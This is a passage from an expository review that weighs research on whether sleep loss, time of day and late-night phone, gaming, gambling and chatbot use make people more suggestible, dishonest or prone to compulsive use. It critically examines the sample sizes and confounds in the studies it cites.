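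Sleep loss does not make people more cooperative in general. In *Sleep and interrogation*, Krizan, Miller and Meissner (2021) restricted people's sleep and then interviewed them about illegal acts they had committed. The restricted group lost about one night of sleep over two days, according to Technology Networks. Sleep Review reports that in preliminary results this group gave about 7% less information in its first account and felt less motivated to remember. Signing a statement takes less effort than recalling old offences, so both results fit the idea that tired people do whatever is easier.

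### Leading questions and false details

Psychologists measure *interrogative suggestibility*, the tendency to go along with leading questions, by telling people a story and then asking about things that were not in it. In *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details*, Frenda and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Mark Blagrove in which sleep-deprived people gave in to more of these questions than rested people did. They point out that he tested the two groups at different times of day, so the body clock could explain the difference. The sleep-deprived participants may also have said yes without remembering anything falsely. Poor memory of the story is another possible explanation, since someone who has forgotten it has little basis for rejecting a leading question. An earlier study, *Interrogative suggestibility* (Blagrove, Cole-Morgan and Lambe, 1994), found that sleep-deprived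 people remembered the story less well.

The false-memory experiment separated some of these possibilities. Its 104 participants looked at photographs of events such as a man breaking into a car. They later read an account with several wrong details and took a test on the photographs. Some had been awake for 24 hours before they saw the photographs, while others saw them rested and then stayed awake before reading the account. Sleep loss increased false memories only in people who were sleep-deprived when they saw the photographs. Apparently they had stored the scene poorly, so they had less to check the false details against. This suggests that sleep-deprived people are most open to false claims about things they learned while sleep-deprived, though an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate effect on memories formed while rested.

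In the confession experiment, the false accusation concerned a visit a week earlier, before any participant had lost a night's sleep for the study. A poorly stored memory is therefore unlikely to explain why participants signed the confession, and it is more likely that they gave in to the request.

Sleep doesn't always protect memory. Calvillo and colleagues studied 177 people and found that false details had more influence on those who had slept before the test. In *The Complex Interaction Between Sleep-Related Information, Misinformation, and Sleep Health*, Bragazzi and Garbarino (2024) suggest that sleep may preserve the gist of an event at the expense of its details, or help people absorb the misinformation. But in *Sleep does not cause false memories on a story-based test of suggestibility*, van Rijn, Carter and colleagues (2017) found no such effect with a story. Bragazzi and Garbarino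 still state without qualification that sleep deprivation makes people more suggestible, which is a stronger claim than these memory studies can support.

### Shortcuts in reading and shopping

Tired people may also rely more on appearances. Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018), in *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, showed students an unattractive refrigerator with a good review and an attractive one with a bad review. The 20 students who had stayed up all night rated the unattractive refrigerator's quality at 3.4 out of 5, while the 19 who had slept at home rated it at 4.2. The sleepless students were also less inclined to buy it. Distraction has a similar effect. But the sleepless students were no more willing than the rested ones to buy the attractive refrigerator.

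The sleepless students also skipped instructions more often. One page had instructions to answer only the last of four questions, but 90% of the sleepless group answered all four, compared with 58% of the other group. After glancing at a 35-page article, the sleepless students estimated it would take them 129 minutes to read, while the other group estimated 77 minutes. A sleepless person might well accept a subscription without reading its terms.

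These results are fragile. Each group had about 20 people, and Engle-Friedman and colleagues made about fifteen comparisons between the groups, of which five were significant. The sleepless students did not, for example, find a jigsaw puzzle more daunting or choose easier arithmetic problems more often. After a strict correction for the number of tests, only the quality rating of the unattractive refrigerator would remain significant.

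### A smaller reward now or a larger one later

Sleep loss might also make people impatient. Psychologists call the loss of value that comes with waiting *delay discounting*, and often describe it with the formula

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is what a reward of size A arriving in D days is worth today, and k measures impatience. With k = 0.01, €50 in 30 days is worth about €38 today, so someone offered €35 now would wait. With k = 0.02, it is worth only about €31, and the same person would take the €35. If a sleepless night raised k, it would make an immediate reward harder to refuse.

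So far there is little evidence that sleep loss makes people more impatient. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (Downey, Haynes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed experiments on people and animals who had gone without sleep, food, drugs or money. The effects varied mostly by the kind of deprivation. Opioid withdrawal, for example, tended to increase discounting, but the three sleep studies found no effect in any of their six comparisons. Their estimates ranged from −0.21 to 0.07 on a scale much like d, where positive numbers mean more impatience. In two of the studies people stayed awake for 24 hours, and in the third they slept six hours a night for four nights.

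These samples were small, with 30 people or fewer in the first two studies and 34 in the third. The reviewers calculated that an experiment testing the same people with and without sleep loss needs 90 participants to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.3. The studies are therefore evidence against a large increase in impatience, but they could have missed a small one.

Another experiment did find more impulsive choices after 21 hours awake. Its participants experienced the delays during the task, and the rewards were uncertain. Downey and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty explains the different result, since other research links sleep loss to riskier choices. The delays could also matter because participants really had to wait, as does someone deciding whether to watch one more video.

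These results differ from those of the day-long experiments by Wiehler and colleagues, in which hard mental work did shift people towards immediate rewards. Both sets of studies are small, so the difference may not hold up in further research. For now, it is a reason not to assume that sleep loss and overwork lead to the same mistakes.

### Losing an hour or two

Late phone use usually shortens sleep rather than preventing it. Neuroscience News' *Exhaustion Loophole* reports researchers' argument that 24 hours awake can impair a suspect more than being legally drunk. Going to bed ninety minutes late disrupts sleep much less, and the experiments on advice and confession did not test it. Krizan and Curran call the confession evidence preliminary and write that nobody has yet established how extreme fatigue must be to have an effect. They add that people cope fairly well with a little fatigue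 if they can choose how to do a task, and that individuals differ considerably.

There is little direct evidence on short nights. The false-memory researchers also surveyed 193 students, 28 of whom had slept five hours or less the night before. In a questionnaire, they asked whether the students had seen film of the plane crash in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001, although no such film exists. Of the short sleepers, 54% said yes, against 33% of the others. In a follow-up interview, 21% of the short sleepers and 20% of the others said yes. The short sleepers also accepted more false details about a set of photographs (33% against 26%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. The researchers did not assign students to short nights, so illness, stress or a chaotic life could explain both the lack of sleep and the wrong answers.

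The refrigerator experiment provides even less evidence about mild sleep loss, because its comparison group slept only 5.9 hours on average. It compared no sleep with short sleep, so the effect of a short night relative to a full one remains unknown.

Sleep loss impairs people more as it accumulates, so a short night plausibly has some effect, but its size can only be guessed. If the effect on signing a confession were proportional to the sleep lost, missing two hours out of eight would produce an effect of d = 0.2, compared with 0.8 for missing all eight. The effect could also be close to zero until the loss becomes severe. An experiment would need about 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably, which is more than four times the confession study's entire sample.

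## Time of day: tired people or different people?

An app rarely has data on how long someone has been awake, but it always has the time of day. If people were easier to persuade at certain hours, an app could time its offers by the clock alone. But people online at 1 a.m. may differ from those online at 10 a.m. in more than tiredness. Andersson and colleagues rejected time of day as a measure of nurses' fatigue because different patients call at different hours.

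### Morning people and evening people

The body clock raises and lowers alertness over roughly 24 hours, and alertness peaks earlier in some people than in others. Researchers call this trait *chronotype* and usually measure it with the 19-question Morningness-Eveningness Questionnaire, according to Hasher, Goldstein and May (2005) in *Circadian Rhythms, Memory, and Aging*. One question asks when a person would get up if she were free to plan her whole day. Most people fall between the morning and evening extremes. May, Hasher and Healey (2023) report that chronotype changes with age in much the same way around the world. Young children tend to be morning types and shift towards evenings between 12 and 14. Most people over 60 are at their best in the morning again.

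Several psychologists have proposed that people judge less carefully and rely more on shortcuts at their off-peak hours. If they are right, the risky hours differ from person to person. For the woman with the subscription offer, 1 a.m. would be one of the worst times if she is a morning type, but if she is an evening type, she may be less alert at 10 a.m.

To test the hypothesis, researchers compare how much morning and evening types' results change between an early and a late hour. If evening types are more gullible in general, they will be more gullible at both hours, so this won't affect the comparison. An effect of the hour that is the same for everyone won't affect it either. Provided that people did not choose their own sessions, any difference between the two changes is the effect of being tested at the wrong time for one's type.

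### Stereotypes and judgments of guilt

The classic experiments of this kind concern prejudice. In *Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics* (Bodenhausen, 1990), participants estimated how likely people were to have certain characteristics and, in a second study, judged students accused of misbehaviour. Stereotypes influenced both kinds of judgment much more when morning types answered in the evening and evening types in the morning.

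Dickinson, Smith and McClelland (2019), in *An Examination of Circadian Impacts on Judgments*, question how such studies define a morning type. Researchers often split their sample at the median questionnaire score and call one half morning types. Probably no more than 10% of young adults are morning types, so most people in that half would have been intermediate or even evening types. Such mislabelling normally makes a real effect look smaller, so the large effects reported are harder to explain.

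Dickinson and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a time that is bad for nearly everyone. They randomly assigned people to answer an online survey between 2 and 4 p.m. or between 3 and 5 a.m. Participants read about four alleged crimes, such as a break-in, and rated the likelihood of guilt from 0 to 100. In the first study, the night group was much sleepier (d = 1.74), but the two groups' guilt ratings were nearly the same.

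The second study, with 370 people who answered at the right time, also varied the strength of the evidence and whether the person was called a "suspect" or a "person of interest". The night group was again much sleepier. Strong evidence raised guilt ratings by about 14 points and the word "suspect" by about 8, and neither effect changed measurably at night. But the estimates are imprecise, and the data are consistent with the effect of evidence being up to 7 points smaller at night, or about half its daytime size. The published version of *An Examination of Circadian Impacts on Judgments* covers three studies, and time of day had no effect on guilt ratings in any of them.

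Dropouts weaken this null result. In the second study, about 60% of those assigned to the afternoon answered on time, compared with about a third of those assigned to the night. People who cope badly at 4 a.m. may have stayed in bed, which would hide part of a real effect. In both of the 2019 paper's studies, people who were often sleepy in the daytime gave higher guilt ratings if they answered at night, so a bad hour may matter mainly to people who are already short of sleep. Dickinson and colleagues had not planned that analysis in the first study, but they found the pattern again in the second, so it is worth testing properly.

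### Persuasion at off-peak hours

Experiments on persuasion suggest that off-peak hours act like a distraction. Martin and Martin (2013), in *Morningness-eveningness orientation and attitude change*, gave 220 people a message against voluntary euthanasia, a position they did not already hold. Some read strong arguments and others weak ones, at 9 a.m. or 7 p.m. Strong arguments changed people's attitudes more than weak ones did at their peak hours, but the quality of the arguments made no reliable difference at off-peak hours. Dickinson and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment by Martin and Marrington as evidence that sleepy people process a message less carefully.

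Martin and Martin found more attitude change at peak hours than at off-peak hours, contrary to the popular belief that tired people are easier to persuade. A persuader with a good case would do better to approach people when they are alert. Martin and Martin's evidence that off-peak readers ignore argument quality is weaker. If the 220 people were divided evenly, about 55 read each kind of message off-peak, and a true difference of d = 0.5 between the messages would go undetected about one time in four.

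Yoon, Lee and Danziger (2007), in *The effects of optimal time of day on persuasion processes*, also found that different parts of a message mattered to older adults at different hours. In the afternoon, usually the worse time for people over 60, their attitudes depended more on whether the picture was related to the message, which is easy to judge. In the morning, their attitudes depended more on something that takes more effort to process. A blog post about the study, *Is there an optimal time for persuading older adults?*, advises advertisers to send simple messages in the afternoon and complex arguments in the morning. This advice is about which message to send at each hour, and it does not show that older people are easier to persuade in the afternoon.

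### Are people less honest in the afternoon?

Research on cheating has tested time of day more often. In *The Morning Morality Effect*, Kouchaki and Smith (2014) used the theory of ego depletion to predict that people would lie and cheat more in the afternoon, because everyday activities use up self-control even after a good night's sleep. In their first two experiments, students watched dots flash on a screen and earned ten times as much for reporting more dots on the right as for reporting more on the left. They gave the higher-paying wrong answer more often in the afternoon sessions. But the students had chosen their own sessions, and Kouchaki and Smith acknowledge that less honest people may prefer afternoons.

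In the other two experiments, people were randomly assigned to the morning or afternoon. In one, 102 people could double their pay by deceiving a partner, and 65% of the afternoon group did so, compared with 43% of the morning group. In the last, 48 people reported how many number puzzles they had solved. Ten of the puzzles were impossible, and the afternoon group claimed to have solved an average of 4.5 of them, compared with 2.6 for the morning group. The effects were about d = 0.5 and d = 0.7, which are large for a few hours of ordinary life, and the samples were small.

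Gunia, Barnes and Sah objected in *The morality of larks and owls* that Kouchaki and Smith had ignored chronotype. According to Herbert's *Virtuous Rhythms*, morning types in the critics' own experiments cheated more in the evening, and evening types tended to cheat more in the morning. One experiment paid people according to the number they said they had rolled on a die. Honest reports should average 3.5, but morning types at night reported an average of 4.55, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Morning People May Act Less Ethically at Night*. The research involved almost 200 people in all, according to the BBC's *Early risers ‘less moral at night’*, so the groups being compared were small. Kouchaki and Smith replied that depletion builds up over the day whatever a person's best hour is, PBS reports.

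Larger samples have not supported a general decline in honesty over the day. For the conference poster *No effect of time of day on dishonest behavior*, Jiang, Gong and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 315 students and 559 male offenders to the morning or afternoon. Students were more dishonest in the afternoon (p = 0.046), while offenders tended to be more dishonest in the morning (p = 0.052). The two groups did different tasks, so the contrast is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues then combined 32 samples with 6,792 people and found an average effect of 0.056 on a scale much like d (95% interval −0.025 to 0.136). This interval rules out an average effect close to those in the original experiments.

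The average effect in a mixed sample could be near zero because morning types become less honest during the day while evening types become more honest, but the student results do not fit this explanation well. Young adults tend to be evening types, so they should have been more honest in the afternoon, but Jiang and colleagues' students and those in Kouchaki and Smith's first two experiments were less honest then.

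### Two and a half years of Italian tweets

Stockinger, Gallotti and Hausladen (2024), in *Early morning hour and evening usage habits increase misinformation-spread*, analysed 18 million posts about COVID-19 from Twitter users in Italy between January 2020 and August 2022. About a million of these posts linked to websites that experts had rated for reliability. The researchers counted a link as "potentially disinformative" if the site was politically biased, published fabricated news, or promoted conspiracy theories or junk science. The ratings applied to whole websites, so an accurate article on a biased site also counted as potentially disinformative.

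To group users by habit, the researchers divided the day into quarter-hours and calculated the share of each user's posts in each one. A clustering algorithm then sorted users with similar daily patterns into three groups. Users with fewer than 240 posts went into a fourth group, because so few posts give little information about a daily pattern.

| Group | Busiest time | Peak share of unreliable links | Share from 6:45 p.m. to 6:30 a.m., compared with daytime | Share outside usual waking hours, compared with inside |
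|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning posters | 9:30 a.m. | 9:45 p.m. | No clear difference | Lower |
| Intermediate posters | Around noon | Between 3:15 and 4:15 a.m. | Higher | Lower |
| Evening posters | 11:15 p.m. | Between 3:15 and 4:15 a.m. | Higher | Lower |
| Infrequent posters | No strong peak | Between 3:15 and 4:15 a.m. | Higher | Higher |

Depending on the hour, 27% to 37% of the rated links that evening posters shared were unreliable, consistently a higher share than in any other group. Some of the apparent effect of night is therefore a difference between people. The peaks before dawn seem to point to fatigue, but the intermediate group's peak may be due to how few posts it made at that hour.

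The last column of the table does not fit a simple fatigue explanation. Stockinger and colleagues took the 16 consecutive hours in which a group posted most as its usual waking time, and treated posts outside those hours as a sign that people had stayed up too long. In three of the four groups, the proportion of unreliable links fell outside those hours, when it should have risen if lack of sleep made people share them.

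This finding is weaker evidence against fatigue than it first appears, because the measure of waking time is crude. The evening posters' waking period ran from 1:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m., so the hours outside it include the whole morning. An evening poster who slept well, got up at nine and tweeted at eleven would count as having stayed up too long. Within the usual waking hours, the pattern fits fatigue somewhat better. Morning posters' unreliable shares peaked about 16 hours after they typically woke, and evening posters' peaked about 14 hours after.

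These peaks could also arise because news organisations post less at night, which leaves fewer reliable articles to share. If a person shares as many unreliable links as usual, those links will then make up a larger share of what they post. During Italy's first lockdown, the unreliable share fell by a fifth among morning posters even though they shared 46% more unreliable links per day than in other periods, because they posted 95% more overall. Stockinger and colleagues mention the supply of news as a possible explanation and say that their data cannot establish what causes the nightly rise.

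### How a changing crowd can look like fatigue

The share of unreliable links can rise at night because different people are posting, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose 10% of morning posters' links are unreliable at every hour, as are 30% of evening posters' links. If morning posters post 80% of the links by day and 20% at night, and evening posters post the rest, the unreliable share rises from 14% by day to 26% at night.

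| | Links from morning posters | Links from evening posters | Unreliable share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80%, of which 10% are unreliable | 20%, of which 30% are unreliable | 8 + 6 = 14% |
| Night | 20%, of which 10% are unreliable | 80%, of which 30% are unreliable | 2 + 24 = 26% |

The overall share of unreliable links nearly doubles at night, although each person is as careful then as by day. If fatigue also raised everyone's share by 2 percentage points at night, the night figure would be 28%, and fatigue would account for 2 points of the 14-point increase.

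Separating users into groups, as Stockinger and colleagues did, removes only part of this problem, because each group still mixes different kinds of users. Suppose 20% of the links that some evening posters share are always unreliable, and 40% for others. When the first kind write 65% of the group's posts, the group's unreliable share is 27%. When they write only 15%, it is 37%. So the whole daily range among evening posters could arise without any individual changing what they share. Stockinger and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the infrequent posters. Some of them may have the habits of evening posters and may write most of the group's posts before dawn.

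Stockinger and colleagues suggest making it harder to react to posts at the riskiest hours. This could slow the spread of unreliable links even if the people online at night are simply different from daytime users, so the cause may matter little to a platform with only that goal. But the study's data do not show that the same person becomes more susceptible at certain hours, as a window of susceptibility would require.

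### Following one person through the day

Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between them. For each user, a researcher can estimate

share of unreliable links = *a* + *b* × night

where *a* is that person's usual daytime share, and "night" is 1 for posts at night and 0 otherwise. The average of *b* across people shows how much individuals change. In the example above, *b* is zero for everyone, although the overall share rises by 12 points. People who post only by day or only at night tell us nothing about *b* and drop out of the analysis. Stockinger and colleagues report averages for groups instead, so their study does not answer this question.

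Even comparing the same person's tweets at different hours would leave other explanations open. She finds fewer news articles to share at 4 a.m., and she may be upset on the nights when she is still awake then. Researchers can remove the first problem by showing her equivalent material at both times, and the second by choosing the hour at random.

Kouchaki and Smith, Jiang and colleagues, and Dickinson and colleagues showed that researchers can cheaply randomise the hour at which people are tested. But their experiments measured cheating and judgments of guilt, and compared different people at different hours. No published experiment appears to have sent the same people persuasive messages at randomly chosen hours of the day and night and compared each person's responses.

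Randomising the hour does not make day and night respondents comparable if the hour affects who answers. Suppose a company sends an offer to equal numbers of morning and evening types, half of each by day and half at night. Morning types accept 10% of the offers they see and evening types 30%, whatever the hour. If 80% of morning types and 20% of evening types see the daytime offer, and the reverse at night, the acceptance rates among those who saw it will be 14% by day and 26% at night, as in the tweet example. Analysing everyone who was sent the offer, including those who never saw it, keeps the groups comparable, but the result then depends on both how susceptible people are and how likely they are to be awake and looking at a phone.

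A better experiment would recruit people who already use an app both by day and late at night. The researchers would randomly choose which of each person's sessions included an offer, then compare how often that person accepted at each time. They would also ask when each person last slept, since at 1 a.m. one may have been awake for eighteen hours and another for ten. Without that question, the experiment could show that the same people are more susceptible late at night, but not whether the cause is their body clock, the hours they have been awake or something else about their evenings.

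## Late-night and compulsive use of phones, games, gambling and chatbots

By 1 a.m. the woman with the subscription offer has been watching short videos for ninety minutes, perhaps longer than she meant to. The hour may not be the reason, because people can use phones for longer than they want at any time of day, and they can use them late at night without wanting to stop. *Compulsive use* is use that continues although the user wants to stop or had planned to. Logs show that late use is common, and an experiment with adults found a good deal of unwanted use. The evidence that the late hour itself weakens self-control is indirect, and some evidence suggests otherwise.

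### How much people use their phones at night

The most detailed figures come from American teenagers. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (2026) describes 657 participants (average age 15) in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, a large US research project. An app on their Android phones logged which program was on the screen. They averaged 50 minutes of phone use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on school nights, with 33 of those minutes on social media, including YouTube.

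Just over half of the teenagers used the phone between midnight and 4 a.m. at least once during the study, for about 24 minutes on average. This group includes teenagers who did so only once, so the figure doesn't show how many regularly use their phones that late. Some of this use may also begin with a notification rather than a failure to put the phone down. CNN cites an earlier analysis of the same project in which 17% of adolescents reported that calls or messages woke them at night, and 20% reported using the phone if they woke up.

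The data on adults are less complete. *Overnight smartphone use* followed 815 young adults for four weeks and compared their phone activity with their reported sleep times. Three-quarters were active in the hour before their reported bedtime, a third in the first two hours after it, and 12% to 15% between three and five hours after it. The study counted outgoing texts, calls, and Facebook likes and status updates, so it missed anyone who was only watching videos. Some participants may also have gone to bed later than they reported.

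In the logs analyzed in *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk*, phone use fell after 11 p.m. and was lowest at about 4 a.m. Night use varied widely between individuals. Some used their phones mainly in the two hours around midnight, some used them on and off all night, and others hardly used them.

People who have trouble controlling their phone use seem to use their phones much more at night. *Treatment readiness and prognosis for problematic smartphone use* reports a median of almost an hour and a half of use between midnight and 6 a.m. But the typical participant's log covered only about a third of the days in a two-week period, and people may have deleted the logging app when they least wanted a record. Even a complete log would not show whether being up late causes these people to lose control or results from it.

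### Do phones delay sleep?

A study published in JAMA Pediatrics in October 2026 followed 425 teenagers for about 18 nights each, or nearly 7,600 nights in total, according to HealthDay (2026). The researchers compared each teenager's sleep across nights. On nights when teenagers used their phones after 10 p.m. for longer than their own average, they fell asleep 64 minutes later and slept 20 minutes less. Each additional minute of use was associated with later and shorter sleep.

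Late-night phone use is clearly linked to late sleep, but it is unclear which causes the other. A teenager who can't sleep may pick up the phone because she is awake. Anyone who stays up an hour longer, for whatever reason, also has another hour to use a phone after 10 p.m., so late sleep and heavy late use go together almost by definition. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring use in a fixed period, such as 10 to 10:30 p.m., on nights when the teenager was awake throughout.

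If teenagers fell asleep 64 minutes later on average but lost only 20 minutes of sleep, they must have made up the other 44 minutes by waking later or lying awake less during the night. The report also links late use to more waking soon after falling asleep, so waking later is the more likely explanation. Many of the heavy nights may therefore have been Fridays, Saturdays or nights in the holidays, when staying up did little harm. A teenager who watches videos until one because she can sleep until ten may have planned to stay up that late.

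The evidence in adults comes from comparing different people. *Direct Measurements of Smartphone Screen-Time* (Christensen, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2016) recorded the screen time of 653 adults and found that those who used their phones more had shorter and poorer sleep. People with insomnia, young children or stressful jobs may both sleep badly and use their phones more, so this is weaker evidence than the teenagers' night-by-night data.

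### Chatbots by the hour

Chatbots are a small part of night-time phone use, at least among the young. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed a monitoring app. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 16% of 13- and 14-year-olds and 22% of 15- to 17-year-olds used an AI app at least once between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. In every age group from age eight up, fewer children used AI apps at night than during school hours or after school.

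Children who used AI apps averaged about half a minute on them a night, compared with 1.24 minutes after school on weekdays. The night period lasted six hours and the after-school period seven, so their hourly use at night was about half that after school, and about the same as during lessons. A few children used the apps far more at night, including one who averaged 84 minutes.

These figures probably understate night use in general. Parents who install a monitoring app may also take phones away at bedtime, and the app mostly counted typing time, which leaves out much of the time spent reading answers. The data also date from when fewer people used chatbots than now. Of the 17 AI apps with at least ten users in the sample, seven were marketed as companions, and it would be useful to know whether children use these later in the evening than they use homework helpers.

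Microsoft has published hourly data on a much larger scale. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) used software to label the topics of 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding business and school accounts. Work was the most common topic on computers between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while religion and philosophy rose in the rankings through the night until dawn. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour.

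The rankings do not show how much people use Copilot at night. Suppose that between 2 p.m. and 2 a.m. conversations about work fall from 1,000 an hour to 10, and those about philosophy fall from 50 to 20. Philosophy would then outrank work, even though people were having fewer than half as many conversations about it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an "introspective night", but their data cannot show whether people become more reflective after midnight or reflective people stay up later. The data on topics also do not show whether people chatted for longer than they intended.

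What a late chat might lead to depends partly on its topic. A chatbot could influence a person who asks it about faith, loneliness or the meaning of her life, whether or not she is tired. If an evening conversation like this changes her mind more than a lunchtime one about spreadsheets, the reason could be the subject rather than the time of day.

### Use that people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, tested whether people use their phones more than they want. For 12 weeks, an app recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and their web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for individual apps. People who always use their phones as they wish have no reason to limit themselves, but this group cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

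The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group to cut back on the apps for three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted and 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks afterward, which suggests that heavy use is partly a habit, with use now leading to more use later.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use, about twice the 16% reduction that the limits achieved. The model allows for people who underestimate their own problem and so set limits that are too loose. The 31% depends on the model's assumptions, while the 16% comes from a direct comparison between randomly assigned groups. Either figure is large enough to support the claim that adults use these apps for longer than they want.

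The experiment did not test whether they do so more at night, because the limits applied to whole days. A simple extension would let people set separate limits for the day and for the hours after 11 p.m. If they restricted a larger share of their night use, it could mean that they trust themselves less at that hour, or that they regret late use more because they lose sleep. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would also have to compare how far people exceed their planned use at each hour.

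Even a larger overshoot at night would not prove that self-control weakens, because there are also fewer interruptions at night. During the day, a bus arriving or a colleague walking in can end a session without any effort from the user, but at 1 a.m. she has to stop on her own. Suppose she has a 10% chance of deciding to stop after each video, day or night, and during the day there is also a 10% chance that something else interrupts her. Her daytime sessions then have a 19% chance of ending after each video (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so they last about five videos on average. Her night sessions last ten on average, although her self-control is the same.

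Gambling records could separate these explanations better than phone logs, because harm is easier to measure in money lost than in minutes spent. Bank transactions already make very large studies possible. In *The association between gambling and financial, social and health outcomes in big financial data*, Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues (2021) used a large British bank's records to link heavier gambling to financial distress, later unemployment and other harms. But those comparisons are between people who gamble more and people who gamble less, and a study of late-night gambling would have to follow the same account from evening to night.

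A study of fatigue and late-night gambling would also have to allow for *loss chasing*, in which a gambler bets more to win back what he has lost. By 1 a.m. he has usually had more time to lose money than by 9 p.m., so his stakes could rise through the evening even if he were fully rested. The fairest comparison is between sessions that started at different hours but have lasted equally long and lost equally much. Betting companies hold the records needed for this. Bank records are less suitable because they show deposits rather than individual bets. If a customer deposits £100 at 8 p.m. and uses it to place fifty bets, some of them at midnight, the bank may record only the 8 p.m. payment.

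### Do people stay up because their self-control has run out?

Going to bed late is the best-studied case of failing to stop an activity in the evening. *Bedtime procrastination* (Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues, 2014) introduced that term for failing to go to bed at the intended time when nothing external prevents it. The definition therefore excludes people who meant to stay up late. It does not require a phone, although one is often involved.

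According to the theory of ego depletion, a day of resisting temptations should leave people less able to go to bed on time. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist in Everyday Life*, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) looked for such an effect by prompting 205 adults several times a day for a week to report their desires. Media use was among the hardest desires to resist, and people who tried to resist it gave in about 42% of the time. As the theory predicts, people were also less successful at resisting a desire if they had resisted others often and recently. But the temptations were not randomly assigned, so a stressful day could have brought many temptations and also made each one harder to refuse.

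Kamphorst, Nauts and colleagues (2018), in *Too Depleted to Turn In*, applied the same idea to bedtime. They asked 218 online workers to recall the previous day in blocks of about three hours and list the desires they had tried to resist. The researchers gave attempts in the last block six times the weight of attempts early in the morning. People with higher totals were somewhat more likely to have put off going to bed (a correlation of 0.21). Two-thirds of all participants had not put it off at all, and the rest had delayed it by a little over an hour on average.

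The details fit the theory less well. Attempts to resist media use had no clear link with bedtime procrastination (a correlation of 0.07). Attempts to resist sleep had the strongest link, perhaps because people who fight off sleep during the day also do so at night, but the overall result still held when Kamphorst and colleagues left out the desire for sleep. They also point out that people who were tired after a late night may have remembered more struggles from the day before, and that someone who has had a hard day may feel entitled to stay up for another episode.

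Kühnel, Syrek and Dreher (2018) got the opposite result in *Why Don't You Go to Bed on Time?*, a study of 108 employees over one working week. The employees rated their willpower each night before going to bed and reported the next morning whether they had gone to bed later than they intended.

| | Kamphorst and colleagues | Kühnel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Different people on one recalled day | The same people on 399 evenings |
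| Measure of depletion | Desires they had tried to resist | Statements such as "Right now, I feel like my willpower is gone" |
| Result | More depleted people delayed bedtime more (correlation 0.21) | People delayed bedtime less on evenings when they were more depleted (correlation 0.17 between willpower and delay) |

The two results are compatible, because people with generally poor self-control may go to bed later even if a temporary loss of willpower doesn't cause late nights. In the diary study too, employees who generally had less willpower put off bedtime slightly more than others, although the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. As with the tweets in the previous section, a difference between people can be mistaken for a change within each person.

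In the diary study, three-quarters of the variation in bedtime procrastination was between one evening and another for the same employee, although some of that is measurement error. Something about the evening evidently matters, but depleted willpower does not seem to be the reason people stay up.

The most likely reason is that tired people want to sleep. Exhaustion makes it harder to follow a plan, but at bedtime it also makes the planned activity, sleeping, more appealing. In the radish experiment, by contrast, exerting self-control did not make the unsolvable puzzle more appealing. Kühnel and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt that it accounts for everything, partly because the result held when they controlled for the previous evening's procrastination. They did not measure tiredness separately.

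The timing of the questionnaire is another weakness. Employees rated their willpower just before going to bed, so on late evenings they rated it after they had already stayed up. Watching a series for an hour may have restored their willpower, so the delay could have caused the higher rating. A rating at a fixed time, say 9 p.m., would avoid this.

Another possible explanation for late nights is the body clock. On Mondays and Tuesdays, evening types put off going to bed more than morning types did, but by Wednesday the difference was no longer clear. Kühnel and colleagues reason that evening types cannot easily fall asleep early at the start of the week, but by midweek have lost enough sleep that they can. On this view, someone who scrolls until 1 a.m. on a Monday may be filling time until her body clock lets her sleep, rather than staying awake because of her phone.

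### What limits and reminders have achieved

Restrictions on use offer another way to test whether the late hour weakens control. If it does, a night-time limit should prevent more unwanted use than an equally long daytime limit. If people merely have more free time at night, they may move their use to another hour or device.

China imposed the best-known restriction of this kind in 2019, when it barred minors from online games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. and limited them to 90 minutes on ordinary days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the rules took effect and found no sign that heavy play became less common (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023).

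This is strong evidence that the rules did not reduce heavy gaming across the players in the data, but weaker evidence about their effect on children. The data did not show which accounts belonged to minors, so adults' play could have masked a fall in heavy gaming among minors. Minors may also have played on a parent's account. The night ban and the daily cap began together, so even a clear fall would not have shown whether the night ban had any effect of its own. The study does not cover the stricter rules China introduced in 2021.

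Reminders are weaker than bans because users can dismiss them. NPR reported in 2024 that, according to internal TikTok documents, a prompt after 60 minutes of use had lowered teenagers' daily time on the app from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The teenagers could continue by entering a passcode. The small effect does not show that they wanted to continue, because a compulsive user would dismiss the prompt just as a satisfied one would. The limits in *Digital Addiction* worked better, perhaps because its adult participants chose them in advance, before the next video was in front of them.

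More active help may keep people from putting off sleep. *Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution–Based Digital Interventions for Sleep Procrastination in Chinese University Students* reports a small randomized trial in which a mobile programme reduced sleep procrastination for at least two months, while the benefits of a face-to-face version faded once the group stopped meeting. The programme addressed sleep rhythms, mood, beliefs, fear of missing out and phone use together, so it may have helped students without improving their ability to put down their phones late at night.

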